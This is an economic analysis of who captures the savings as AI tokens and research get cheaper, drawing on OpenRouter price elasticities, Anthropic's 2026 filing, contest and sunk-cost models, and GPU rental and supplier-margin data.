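| Changes in a host's price, relative to other hosts of that model on the same day | −1.11 |

The first estimate is too close to zero because good models are both more expensive and more popular. The third estimate is the most reliable. It implies that if a host cuts its price by 10%, it sells about 12% more tokens, so its revenue rises by only about 1%.

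A price cut should raise demand less across the whole market than at a single host, since some of the host's extra customers come from other hosts. The same happens between developers. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI discounted two models in the summer of 2026, most of the market share they gained came from other developers' models. If the elasticity for the whole market were 0.8, halving every price would raise token use by 74% and reduce total spending by 13%. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues doubt that cheaper tokens raise total spending in the short run.

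Their evidence has several limits. The margin of error around −1.11 runs from about −0.7 to −1.5, so even a single host's elasticity could be smaller than 1 in size. When customers don't pick a host, OpenRouter's software picks one based partly on price, so part of the measured response comes from the software. The estimates also cover only open-weight models and day-to-day changes. A company may need months to redesign its work around cheaper AI, and Demirer and colleagues accept that the long-run response could be much larger.

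The Azure records suggest that many companies respond slowly. About half used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several relied on one for more than 90% of their use. Azure offered mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so some of these companies may have been buying Claude elsewhere. Still, surveys that count every company with two suppliers as ready to switch may overstate how many are.

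More recent figures that seem to contradict the study may overstate how strongly buyers respond to price. EconoTimes reports a measure of elasticity on OpenRouter that was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.2 in the fourth. If this measure simply compares growth in use with the fall in price, it counts all the growth as a response to price, including growth that came from better models and new customers. In that case, the true response was probably smaller. In the latest four weeks, token use rose 39% and spending didn't grow, which is what an elasticity of 1 would produce.

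CFi.CN reports that large companies tend to keep what they save, while growing companies with products built around AI use more AI. Large companies therefore end up with smaller bills, while the growing companies get more output for the same money.

### Why a lower price is not yet pass-through

Price data alone don't give a pass-through rate, which also depends on how much the serving cost fell. The price in Ramp's index fell by 47 cents. The pass-through rate was 0.78 if the cost of serving those tokens fell by 60 cents, and 1.57 if it fell by 30 cents. Prices can also fall when automated research has saved nothing. In each row below, the average price drops from $10 to $8 per million tokens.

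| Cause | Serving cost | Pass-through of savings from research |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems write more efficient software | $6 to $4 | 1 |
| Chips get cheaper | $6 to $4 | Undefined, because suppliers made the saving |
| The developer accepts a thinner margin | $6, unchanged | Undefined, because there is no saving |
| Buyers trade down from a $16 model to a $4 one | Unchanged for each model | Undefined, because no model's price changed |

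In the last row, buyers at first use equal amounts of the two models. When the expensive model's share drops to a third, the average price falls to $8.

Cheaper chips probably don't explain the fall in token prices in 2026. According to EconoTimes, the cost of renting AI chips rose in November while the average token price fell 39%. The rent on an older chip is an imperfect guide to the cost of producing a token, though, because a newer chip can rent for more and still produce each token more cheaply. Du attributes the whole long-run decline to better software and model design, not hardware. But Du's figure for software is a residual, the part of the decline that the measured inputs don't explain. If the calculation used prices in place of costs, that figure would also include any fall in margins.

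Thinner margins probably explain some of the lowest prices. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), these prices are below the cost of serving the models, and lenders cover the difference. Buyers benefit while that lasts, but prices could rise again without any change in technology. Anthropic's gross margin was rising in the first half of 2026, so thinner margins don't explain every developer's prices.

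Buyers were also switching to cheaper models in late summer. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September, and Ramp heard from companies that were making a cheaper model the default for their staff.

In October, by contrast, the top models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5%, according to Kharazian, in roughly the same month that the average price fell 21%. If buyers had only moved from top models to cheaper ones at unchanged prices, the top models' share of spending would have fallen too. The average price paid must therefore have fallen within at least one of the two groups. Developers may have cut prices, or buyers may have reused more stored text or chosen cheaper models within the same group. Only the price cuts could be pass-through, and only if serving costs had fallen first.

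## Whether developers keep the margin or buy more compute

An analyst needs a developer's accounts to find out what it does with its margin, and most AI developers keep theirs private. Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, and it added third-quarter figures a week later. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) calls the filing the first largely audited look at a leading AI company's finances, though the 2026 figures are unaudited.

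### Reading Anthropic's accounts

The largest number in Anthropic's accounts, a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, is a poor measure of how the business performed. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that $94.3 billion of it comes from loans that will turn into shares, and from similar contracts. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed these investors, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though Anthropic pays out no cash.

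The operating result is more useful, because it compares revenue with the cost of running the company.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Everything else | Operating result | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion | −$1.7 billion | 72 cents |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion | $974 million | 48 cents |
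| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.7 billion | −$567 million | 58 cents |

The third-quarter compute figure comes from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter figure is the half-year total of $8.945 billion from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), minus the second-quarter figure of $5.6 billion from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

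Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion and its compute spending by $2.2 billion, or 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Between the second and third quarters, compute spending rose by 80 cents for each extra dollar. An analyst could conclude that Anthropic was starting to keep its margin or that compute was absorbing nearly all of it, depending on which of the two periods they looked at.

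The third quarter was also unusual. Without the $2.0 billion charge for its donation scheme, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion. If compute had stayed at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have spent $1.7 billion less on it, enough to make a profit even with the donation charge. Some of the increase from 48 cents was due to the high price of short-term compute.

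Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this margin fell from 19% to 15%. Adjusted operating profit still rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, as revenue grew by almost half. Employees receive much of their share of any saving as stock awards, so the adjusted figure excludes much of what they gain.

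Buyers received some of the gain directly. According to Nolan, lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Revenue would otherwise have been $17.6 billion, so these cuts saved buyers around 3%. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs $20 per million written tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 5. The $600 million is much smaller than the $4.3 billion increase in compute, but it excludes the value of getting a better model at the old price.

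Most of the money for compute has come from customers. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the same period, but that included non-cash charges. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion.

Shareholders can gain even if Anthropic never pays a dividend. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic's paper loss on its loans is a paper profit for the investors who lent it the money. Amazon, for example, gained $12.3 billion in one quarter, mostly on its Anthropic shares. That wealth depends on profits Anthropic has yet to make, and it would shrink if competition forced Anthropic to pass future savings on to buyers.

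### How an 85% margin fits with a loss

A day or so after the filing, Palazzolo's press article *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gave a much healthier figure. The headline doesn't define the margin, but the accounts show that it can't include all compute costs. Those took 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third, which would leave a margin of at most 52% and 42%. The 85% figure must leave out most of the compute bill, and is probably a gross margin on serving.

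If that reading is right, and the margin also held in the third quarter, the accounts would break down like this:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion |
| Serving cost, 15% of revenue | −$2.5 billion |
| Gross profit | $14.4 billion |
| Other compute, including research and training | −$7.3 billion |
| Everything else | −$7.7 billion |
| Operating result | −$0.6 billion |

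Serving would then take only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute. At a gross margin of 70%, close to what Nishball and colleagues estimated in May, it would take just over half, $5.1 billion, and leave $4.8 billion for other uses. Estimates of how much margin goes into research therefore depend heavily on how gross margin is defined. A developer that books the cost of free users' requests as marketing reports a higher gross margin than one that counts it as serving, even if both have the same costs.

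### When the compute is already paid for

Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and almost all the rest by 2045, according to Sacra. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases.

The contracts in the October filing totalled $630 billion at the time, and Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that leases its aircraft. Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays for it whether or not customers use it all.

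Because of these contracts, a developer doesn't spend less right away when a model becomes cheaper to run. Suppose that Anthropic has rented $1 billion worth of chips to serve its customers, and a better kernel halves the chip time they need. Anthropic still owes the $1 billion and can't spend less until it signs its next contracts, but it now has $500 million worth of idle chips. It can use them for experiments or for new customers, though attracting new customers will probably require a price cut.

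New shareholders will help pay for the commitments. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, which is less than the commitments due in the first year.

Compute expense will also become harder to compare from year to year. Anthropic used to buy most of its compute as a service and record the cost as the capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that it is now taking on equipment leases directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. They add that accountants treat such leases more like investments and spread the cost over time. An analyst should therefore follow cash payments and commitments as well as the reported expense.

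### What the accounts leave out

Strauss and O'Reilly's main complaint is that the filing contains no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token. It also doesn't show how much of the contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use. US regulators already require oil and gas producers to report their output, average price and average cost per barrel, and Strauss and O'Reilly want the equivalent from AI developers.

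The change in revenue per token depends heavily on the missing token volumes. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter. If its customers used twice as many tokens as in the second quarter, revenue per token fell 27%. If they used three times as many, it fell 51%. Either drop could have happened with price cuts worth only 3%, because customers also switch models and reuse stored text.

More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the company also doesn't disclose what it pays each of them for distribution.

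Less is public about OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors, using figures first reported by the journalist Ed Zitron, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue that year, while Anthropic spent $1.04 in the first nine months of 2026. The different periods make this a poor comparison of the two companies, but the figures show that OpenAI had no operating profit to keep in 2025. It would have used any saving it didn't pass on to reduce the amount it needed from investors or to buy more compute.

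### Why rivals spend what they save

A developer might want to keep its margin and still have good reason to spend it. The economist Gordon Tullock's model of a contest shows why. Suppose that n equal developers compete for a prize worth V, such as the profit from having the best model for a year. Each runs e experiments at a cost of k each, and its chance of winning is its share of the total number of experiments, E. Its expected profit is:

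V × e/E − k × e

One more experiment raises the developer's chance of winning by (E − e)/E², so it keeps adding experiments until V(E − e)/E² = k. Since the developers are equal, e is E/n, and rearranging gives:

total spending = kE = V(n − 1)/n

Total research spending does not depend on k, the cost of an experiment. If three developers compete for a prize of $12 billion, they spend a total of $8 billion on research, which pays for 8,000 experiments at $1 million each. If AI halves the cost of an experiment, they still spend $8 billion but run 16,000 experiments.

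| Developers | Share of the prize spent on research | Share left as profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

All three developers would be better off if they all spent less. Each spends $2.67 billion for a one-in-three chance of winning $12 billion, an expected profit of $1.33 billion. If they all halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and their expected profits would double. But a developer that halved its spending alone would have only a 20% chance of winning and an expected profit of $1.07 billion. Mowshowitz finds similar reasoning about safety in Anthropic's filing, where the company would slow down developing its most advanced models only if the whole industry did.

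The result holds only if the prize stays the same size and winning depends on research effort as closely as the formula assumes. Better models could make the prize larger, and price competition could make it smaller. If luck matters more than the formula assumes, developers spend less.

Above all, research has to get cheaper for every developer. Suppose only two developers compete for a $12 billion prize, each spending $3 billion, and experiments then become half as expensive for one of them. Both now spend $2.67 billion. The developer with the cheaper experiments wins two times out of three, and its expected profit rises from $3 billion to $5.33 billion, while its rival's falls to $1.33 billion. A developer that keeps its best AI researcher to itself can therefore keep much of the gain, at least until its rivals have one as good.

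### Research bills that grow with the market

In the earlier example of cheaper research, new developers entered the market and the price fell because the cost of building a competitive model was fixed. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that companies in some industries choose this cost themselves. Where research or advertising makes customers willing to pay more, existing companies spend more on it as the market grows, which keeps newcomers out.

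Suppose customers spend $36 billion a year on AI whatever the price, and n equal developers compete by choosing how much to sell. Each developer then makes a profit, before research costs, of total revenue divided by n². With three developers, that is $4 billion each, which just covers a research bill of $4 billion. Suppose annual spending then grows to $144 billion.

| | Developers | Research bill of each | Price |
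|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | $4 billion | 1.5 times serving cost |
| After, if a competitive model still costs $4 billion | 6 | $4 billion | 1.2 times serving cost |
| After, if developers compete on quality | 3 | $16 billion | 1.5 times serving cost |

In this version of Sutton's model, a developer that makes its model 1% better than its rivals' raises its earnings before research costs by 2(n − 1)²/n percent, or 2.67% with three developers. It keeps improving the model until another 1% would raise its research costs by the same percentage as its earnings. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the market or the price of an experiment, so neither changes the number of developers. If AI makes research cheaper, the three developers spend as much as before and build better models. Users get that extra quality, but not the lower prices that new developers would have brought.

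The AI market partly fits Sutton's model. The number of closed-model developers on OpenRouter hardly changed in 2025 while the market grew, as Sutton would predict, but dozens of other developers entered with open-weight models. Sutton's model also predicts that research spending grows in line with revenue. Anthropic's revenue was 3.6 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first, and its compute bill was 2.9 times as high. That is fairly close to the prediction, but the bill includes the compute used to run models for customers, which would have grown with sales anyway.

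### What cheap research labour does to the compute bill

AI makes the researchers' work cheaper, but it doesn't directly make the chips for experiments any cheaper. How a developer responds depends on how well extra work can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, s, from how each company's compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute:

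ln(research compute / staff) = s × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant for each company

Compute and labour can easily replace each other if s is above 1, but if s is below 1, more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the developers' use of compute per employee had risen by even more, as one would expect if compute and labor were good substitutes.

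Whitfill and Wu then accounted for growth in model size. Testing whether an idea works on a leading model requires an experiment on a model of nearly that size, and such an experiment used far more compute in 2024 than in 2014. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet developers were spending a larger share of their money on them. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

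To see what the two estimates imply, suppose a developer splits a $100 million research budget equally between labour and experiments, and AI then does the same labour at a tenth of the price. The middle row uses an elasticity of 1, which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed and Cotra's square-root formula implies.

| Elasticity of substitution | Spent on AI labour | Spent on experiments | Research output |
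|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9 million | $91 million | 1.8 times as much |
| 1 | $50 million | $50 million | 3.2 times as much |
| 2.58 | $97 million | $3 million | 6.6 times as much |

With an elasticity of 0, the developer puts almost everything it saves on labour into experiments, and even free labour would only double its output. With an elasticity of 2.58, it cuts back on experiments and pays for a huge amount of AI labour. But AI labour runs on chips too, so almost all of the $100 million goes to compute in every row. The elasticity determines how much research the developer gets for its money but has little effect on how much of that money goes to chip owners.

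Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute everywhere, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That implies the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate of 2.58 uses better data, but if the model behind it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. The data also end before AI systems did much of the research.

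### A delayed benefit or a race

If developers spend their savings on research, users may later get better models that are worth the money spent. But users may gain very little if most of the research only decides which developer is ahead. How much users benefit depends on how much sooner the extra spending brings improvements.

In the earlier example, serving a million tokens becomes $2 cheaper and the price stays at $10. Suppose the developer spends the $2 on research for a year, which brings forward a model worth $3 more per million tokens to buyers at the same price. If customers use tokens at a steady rate, they break even compared with a price cut when the better model arrives eight months sooner. They are better off if it arrives a year sooner, but get back only 50 cents of the $2 if it arrives two months sooner.

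Duplicated research makes the gain to users more likely to fall short. When three developers secretly run the same experiment, they pay for it three times, and users benefit from only one result. But rivals copy many successful ideas within months, and users of every model then benefit from research that one developer paid for. The contest formula leaves out this benefit because it includes only the winner's prize.

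Some data would help to distinguish a delayed benefit from a race:

| What to measure | Delayed benefit | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted prices two to four quarters after research spending rises | Fall faster than before | Fall at the old rate |
| Research spending per point on a capability index | Steady or falling | Rising |
| Overlap between developers' experiments | Small | Large |

Anthropic's research spending per point probably rose over the past year, because its compute spending grew faster than its pace of progress. That fits a race to buy more compute better than it fits developers keeping the margin. But a point gained in 2026 may be worth more to buyers than one gained in 2024, for instance if it lets a model finish a job that previously needed a person. Opus's price has stayed the same or fallen through several better versions, which suggests that users have been getting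 at least part of the benefit.

Anthropic could settle much of this question by publishing quarterly figures on how it splits its compute between serving, training and experiments, and on each model's cost per token. An analyst could then compare a rise in research spending with what the next models cost to run, what buyers paid for them and how much better they were.

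## When chip and power suppliers take the saving

Chip owners can take part of a software saving by raising their rents. Better software makes each chip-hour more useful, which pushes rents up. But it also increases the supply of tokens, which lowers token prices and leaves developers with less to spend on chips. Whether rents rise or fall depends on how much customers increase their use of AI when it gets cheaper.

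### Better software on a fixed number of chips

Suppose the world has K chips, each of which serves A tokens an hour, and nobody can build more for now. The number of tokens served per hour is:

T = A × K

Suppose also that demand has a constant elasticity ε. At a price of p, customers then use D × p^(−ε) tokens, where D reflects the size of the market. The price settles where customers use exactly what the chips can produce:

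p = (D / AK)^(1/ε)

The token price therefore moves with A^(−1/ε). A chip earns A × p an hour, so its earnings move with A^(1 − 1/ε). If a chip at first serves 1 million tokens an hour at $6 per million, doubling A has these effects:

| Elasticity of demand | New token price | Change | Chip's new hourly earnings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.24 | −29% | $8.49 | +41% |
| 1 | $3.00 | −50% | $6.00 | 0% |
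| 0.5 | $1.50 | −75% | $3.00 | −50% |

A discovery that doubles the work each chip does can make chip owners richer or poorer, depending on the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 2, customers spend more in total on the same number of chips, so each chip earns more. If it is 0.5, each chip earns half as much.

Buyers gain in every row. With an elasticity of 2, their consumer surplus and the chip's earnings each rise by $2.49 per chip-hour. Chip owners receive 1 − 1/ε of the combined gain, where ε is the elasticity. They receive 10% at an elasticity of 1.11, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for a single host, and they lose if the elasticity is below 1. They would need an elasticity of 10 to receive 90%, so a shortage of chips alone doesn't let suppliers take nearly all of the gain.

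These results assume that every developer has the better software. If only one does, it pays $6 for a chip-hour, sells 2 million tokens at almost the old price and keeps about $6 extra. Once its rivals have the software too, the price of a million tokens falls to $4.24 if elasticity is 2, and developers bid the rent up to $8.49 a chip-hour. Customers gain $3.51 of the $6 and the chip's owner gains $2.49. A developer that had fixed its rent at $6 for three years would keep the $2.49 until the contract ended.

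DeepSeek's efficient models were an early test. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for AI, lost $589 billion of market value in one day in January 2025 because investors feared that efficiency would reduce demand for its chips, according to Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026). But SemiAnalysis found that rents for Nvidia's H200 chip, which had been falling, briefly rose after the launch. That looks like elastic demand, although some of the new customers may have wanted the chips to run DeepSeek's open-weight model. The rise was also temporary, because new chips kept arriving.

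### When supply catches up

High rents encourage companies to build more chips. Suppose the number of chips rises by s percent for every 1% rise in what a chip earns. The token price then moves with A^(−(1+s)/(ε+s)), and earnings per chip with A^((ε−1)/(ε+s)). With an elasticity of demand of 2, a doubling of A has these effects:

| Supply response, s | Token price | Earnings per chip | Number of chips |
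|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | −29% | +41% | Unchanged |
| 1 | −37% | +26% | +26% |
| 3 | −43% | +15% | +52% |
| Unlimited | −50% | Unchanged | +100% |

In the last row, buyers get the whole saving, but chip makers sell twice as many chips. A supplier's growing profit therefore doesn't show that it took the saving.

Supply shrinks more slowly than it grows, because chips don't disappear when rents fall. If demand is inelastic and software improves, chip owners may earn less for years, until the chips wear out or demand grows.

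Over time, rental prices should move towards the cost of supplying another chip-hour, including a normal return for the owner. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* put the cost of installing and running an H100 at $50,000 or more, before electricity and cooling. Over a five-year life, an owner renting by the hour needed about $2.85 an hour to beat the stock market. Income above that, after allowing for risk, is scarcity rent.

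A working chip also needs memory, packaging, a building and power, and any of these can be scarce instead of the chip. Suppose a chip-hour rents for $9 and all its inputs would cost $4 if none were scarce. If memory is the bottleneck, memory makers can charge up to $5 more per chip-hour. When they build enough plants, power may become the bottleneck, and the $5 can go to the owners of sites that already have a grid connection. Buyers get the $5 only when no input is scarce.

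Wing's figures suggest this will take longer for some inputs than others. Customers of the chip manufacturer TSMC wait 52 to 78 weeks for the packaging that joins processors to memory. Samsung's finance chief doesn't expect new memory plants to help much before about 2029. GE Vernova's gas turbines are sold out into 2031, and the median power project waits more than five years to connect to the grid.

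### What a chip-hour cost in 2026

Rising rents on Nvidia's newer chips were the clearest sign of scarcity. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) cites an index of completed rentals from the data company Ornn. Renting a B200 chip cost 48% more in late November than in late August, even after a recent drop.

| Nvidia chip | Rent per hour, late November 2026 | Fall from its autumn peak |
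|---|---|---|
| B300 | $10.87 | 24% |
| B200 | $9.07 | 9% |
| H200 | $6.53 | 16% |

Rental prices for older chips rose less or fell. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. For chips from 2020 to 2023 it rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older ones it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of the movement in these medians comes from month-to-month changes in which chips are advertised, rather than in their prices.

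The level of H100 rental prices is harder to establish than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for completed rentals in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. Amazon was charging $5.97 for prepaid H100 capacity that month, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Following one index over time is more reliable than comparing prices from different indexes.

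An H100 rented for $2.74, slightly less than Latent Space's figure of $2.85. That suggests little scarcity rent on a chip bought at the original price. But many H100s were already several years old, and an owner who had expected the rental price to keep falling as the chips aged was still doing well.

Several cloud companies raised their prices. Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October, as Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*. Its larger competitor CoreWeave raised prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*. Longer contracts let a provider keep charging high rates after the shortage ends. Amazon, by contrast, had cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025, IntuitionLabs reports.

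### What Anthropic paid for chips at short notice

Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter included a premium over its multi-year contracts. SpaceX's prices give a rough idea of how large such a premium can be. Until November, SpaceX charged customers with small clusters $15 to $15.50 an hour for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. That was roughly 25% to 55% more than the $10 to $12 or so that large customers paid. If Anthropic's premium was similar, it came to between $1.0 billion and $1.8 billion. Even a 13% premium would have cost more than Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million.

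SpaceX, one of Anthropic's large suppliers, is also a rival because it owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting the Colossus 1 data centre to its others and rented it out for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had little use for the chips itself, so much of what it could charge depended on how badly others needed them.

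Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have paid a large premium for Colossus 1. The data centre has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, so $15 billion a year is $5.71 an hour per H100 equivalent. That is about twice what customers actually paid to rent H100s in October, but it overstates the rent because the deal also included part of a second data centre.

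The payments have grown since. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once all the capacity is available. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute between July and September. But from early 2027 the contract can end on 90 days' notice. Anthropic executives have told analysts it won't continue past mid-2027, but Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says Anthropic will probably want even more capacity.

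### Rising rents and falling token prices

In the autumn, B200 rents rose 48% while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to 75 cents per million. The fixed-chips model could explain both changes if each chip served 2.9 times as many tokens as three months earlier and the elasticity of demand was about 1.6.

Software alone probably didn't improve that much in three months. Customers may have reused more stored text, which needs little chip time. Growth in demand for AI would also have raised rents, even without any change in software. Anthropic uses many chips from Amazon and Google under older contracts, so its costs don't necessarily follow the B200's rent. The figures show that chip owners gained while token buyers paid less, but not how much of either change came from automated research.

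By late November, the shortage seemed to be easing. SpaceX had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters to the $10 to $12 that large customers paid. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that Anthropic was giving up about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. New US rules against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in South-East Asia could free more chips for American customers.

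Musk disputes that rents are falling generally. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him saying that clusters of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, while some of the tightly connected clusters that developers need for large training runs were getting much more expensive. Musk has an interest in this claim because SpaceX rents out these chips, but the distinction is plausible. If it holds, serving costs could fall while research costs keep rising.

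Average earnings per chip equal total spending on tokens divided by the number of chips that serve them, so checking whether they are rising requires no estimate of elasticity or software efficiency. If spending grows 50% and the number of chips grows 80%, each chip earns 17% less. JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, so spending has to grow quickly to keep rents where they are.

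### Margins along the supply chain

| Company | Period | Revenue | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% gross, 67% operating |
| TSMC | April to June 2026 | $40.2 billion | 67.7% gross |
| SK hynix (memory) | Latest results in August 2026 | Up 257% | 76% operating |
| Micron (memory) | Latest results in August 2026 | – | Above 80% gross |

The first row comes from Nvidia's own results, and the others come from Wing, a venture capital firm that invests in technology. Operating margins are lower than gross margins because they also subtract the costs of research, sales and administration, so SK hynix was keeping more of each dollar of revenue than Nvidia.

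Nvidia's operating profit of $77.5 billion was more than four times Anthropic's revenue in a similar period. Its revenue doubled in a year, mostly because it sold more, and its gross margin rose only from 73.4% to 74.8%. If Nvidia had raised its prices by 48%, as much as B200 rental prices rose, and its costs hadn't changed, its gross margin would have reached 82%. Companies that already owned chips therefore seem to have received most of the recent increase in scarcity rent.

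A supplier's margin can stay the same while its prices rise. Wing reports that memory makes up about 45% of the cost of building a Blackwell chip. If memory doubled in price and Nvidia didn't change its own, a gross margin of 75% would fall to about 64%. To keep it at 75%, Nvidia would have to raise its price by 45%, and its customers would pay for the memory shortage. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71% or 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Rising memory costs could be one reason.

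Nvidia's high margins haven't stopped tokens from getting cheaper to produce. Wing puts the cost of a million tokens from a typical model at about 20 cents on Nvidia's previous generation of chips and 2 to 5 cents on Blackwell. Nvidia can keep three quarters of a chip's price as gross profit and still leave its customers with most of the improvement if performance rises much faster than the price.

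Electricity has become far more expensive to secure, but this has had little direct effect on the cost of a token. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Northern Virginia's data centres, pays power plants to be available. The payment rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $333.44 three auctions later. OpenAI's data centres used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, by Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, the new price adds only about 1.6 cents to the cost of an H100-hour.

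Scarce power matters more because it limits how many chips can run. Data-centre rents in Northern Virginia have roughly doubled since 2022, and only 0.3% of the space is vacant. The last four capacity auctions held by PJM, the regional grid operator, cost $63.6 billion. PJM's independent monitor attributes 46% of that to data centres, though PJM partly disputes this. Other electricity customers pay part of the bill whether or not they use AI.

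### How much of the world's compute developers use

The fixed-chips model treats all chips as if they served tokens, but many do other work, such as choosing advertisements. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The total was probably still below half with xAI and the main AI laboratories at Google and Meta included.

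Developers can get more chips by outbidding other users, even if the world's supply is fixed. When demand is elastic, rents therefore rise less and token prices fall further than in the model. When demand is inelastic, other users can take over some of the chips developers no longer need, which limits the fall in rents.

This cushion may not last. Epoch AI considers what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their use every year, while the total only tripled. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. They could then keep quadrupling their use only if total compute also quadrupled, which would require investment to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion. Suppliers could charge developers more once those developers could no longer get extra compute by outbidding other users.

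Epoch AI thinks the two companies were already the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in rents by May 2026.

### Whether suppliers can keep their margins

The main argument that scarcity will last is that suppliers can't build quickly. Memory plants and grid connections take years, and Dell's chief operating officer expects the compute shortage to be larger in 2027 than in 2026. SemiAnalysis didn't think SpaceX's price cut marked the end of the boom. It had already assumed a rent of about $12 an hour for one of Nvidia's best chips, and still expected good returns on new Blackwell data centres. In November, however, a senior trader at Goldman Sachs called oversupply a bigger medium-term risk than power or permits.

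High margins also attract competitors. Wing cites a forecast that shipments of chips designed for particular companies will grow 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for general-purpose AI chips like Nvidia's. Amazon's chips provided Anthropic with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, perhaps half of its compute. Google has begun selling its chips to others, and the investment bank Evercore expects those sales to reach $75 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes. Google would still be a much smaller seller than Nvidia, whose data-centre business earned $107.6 billion in one quarter.

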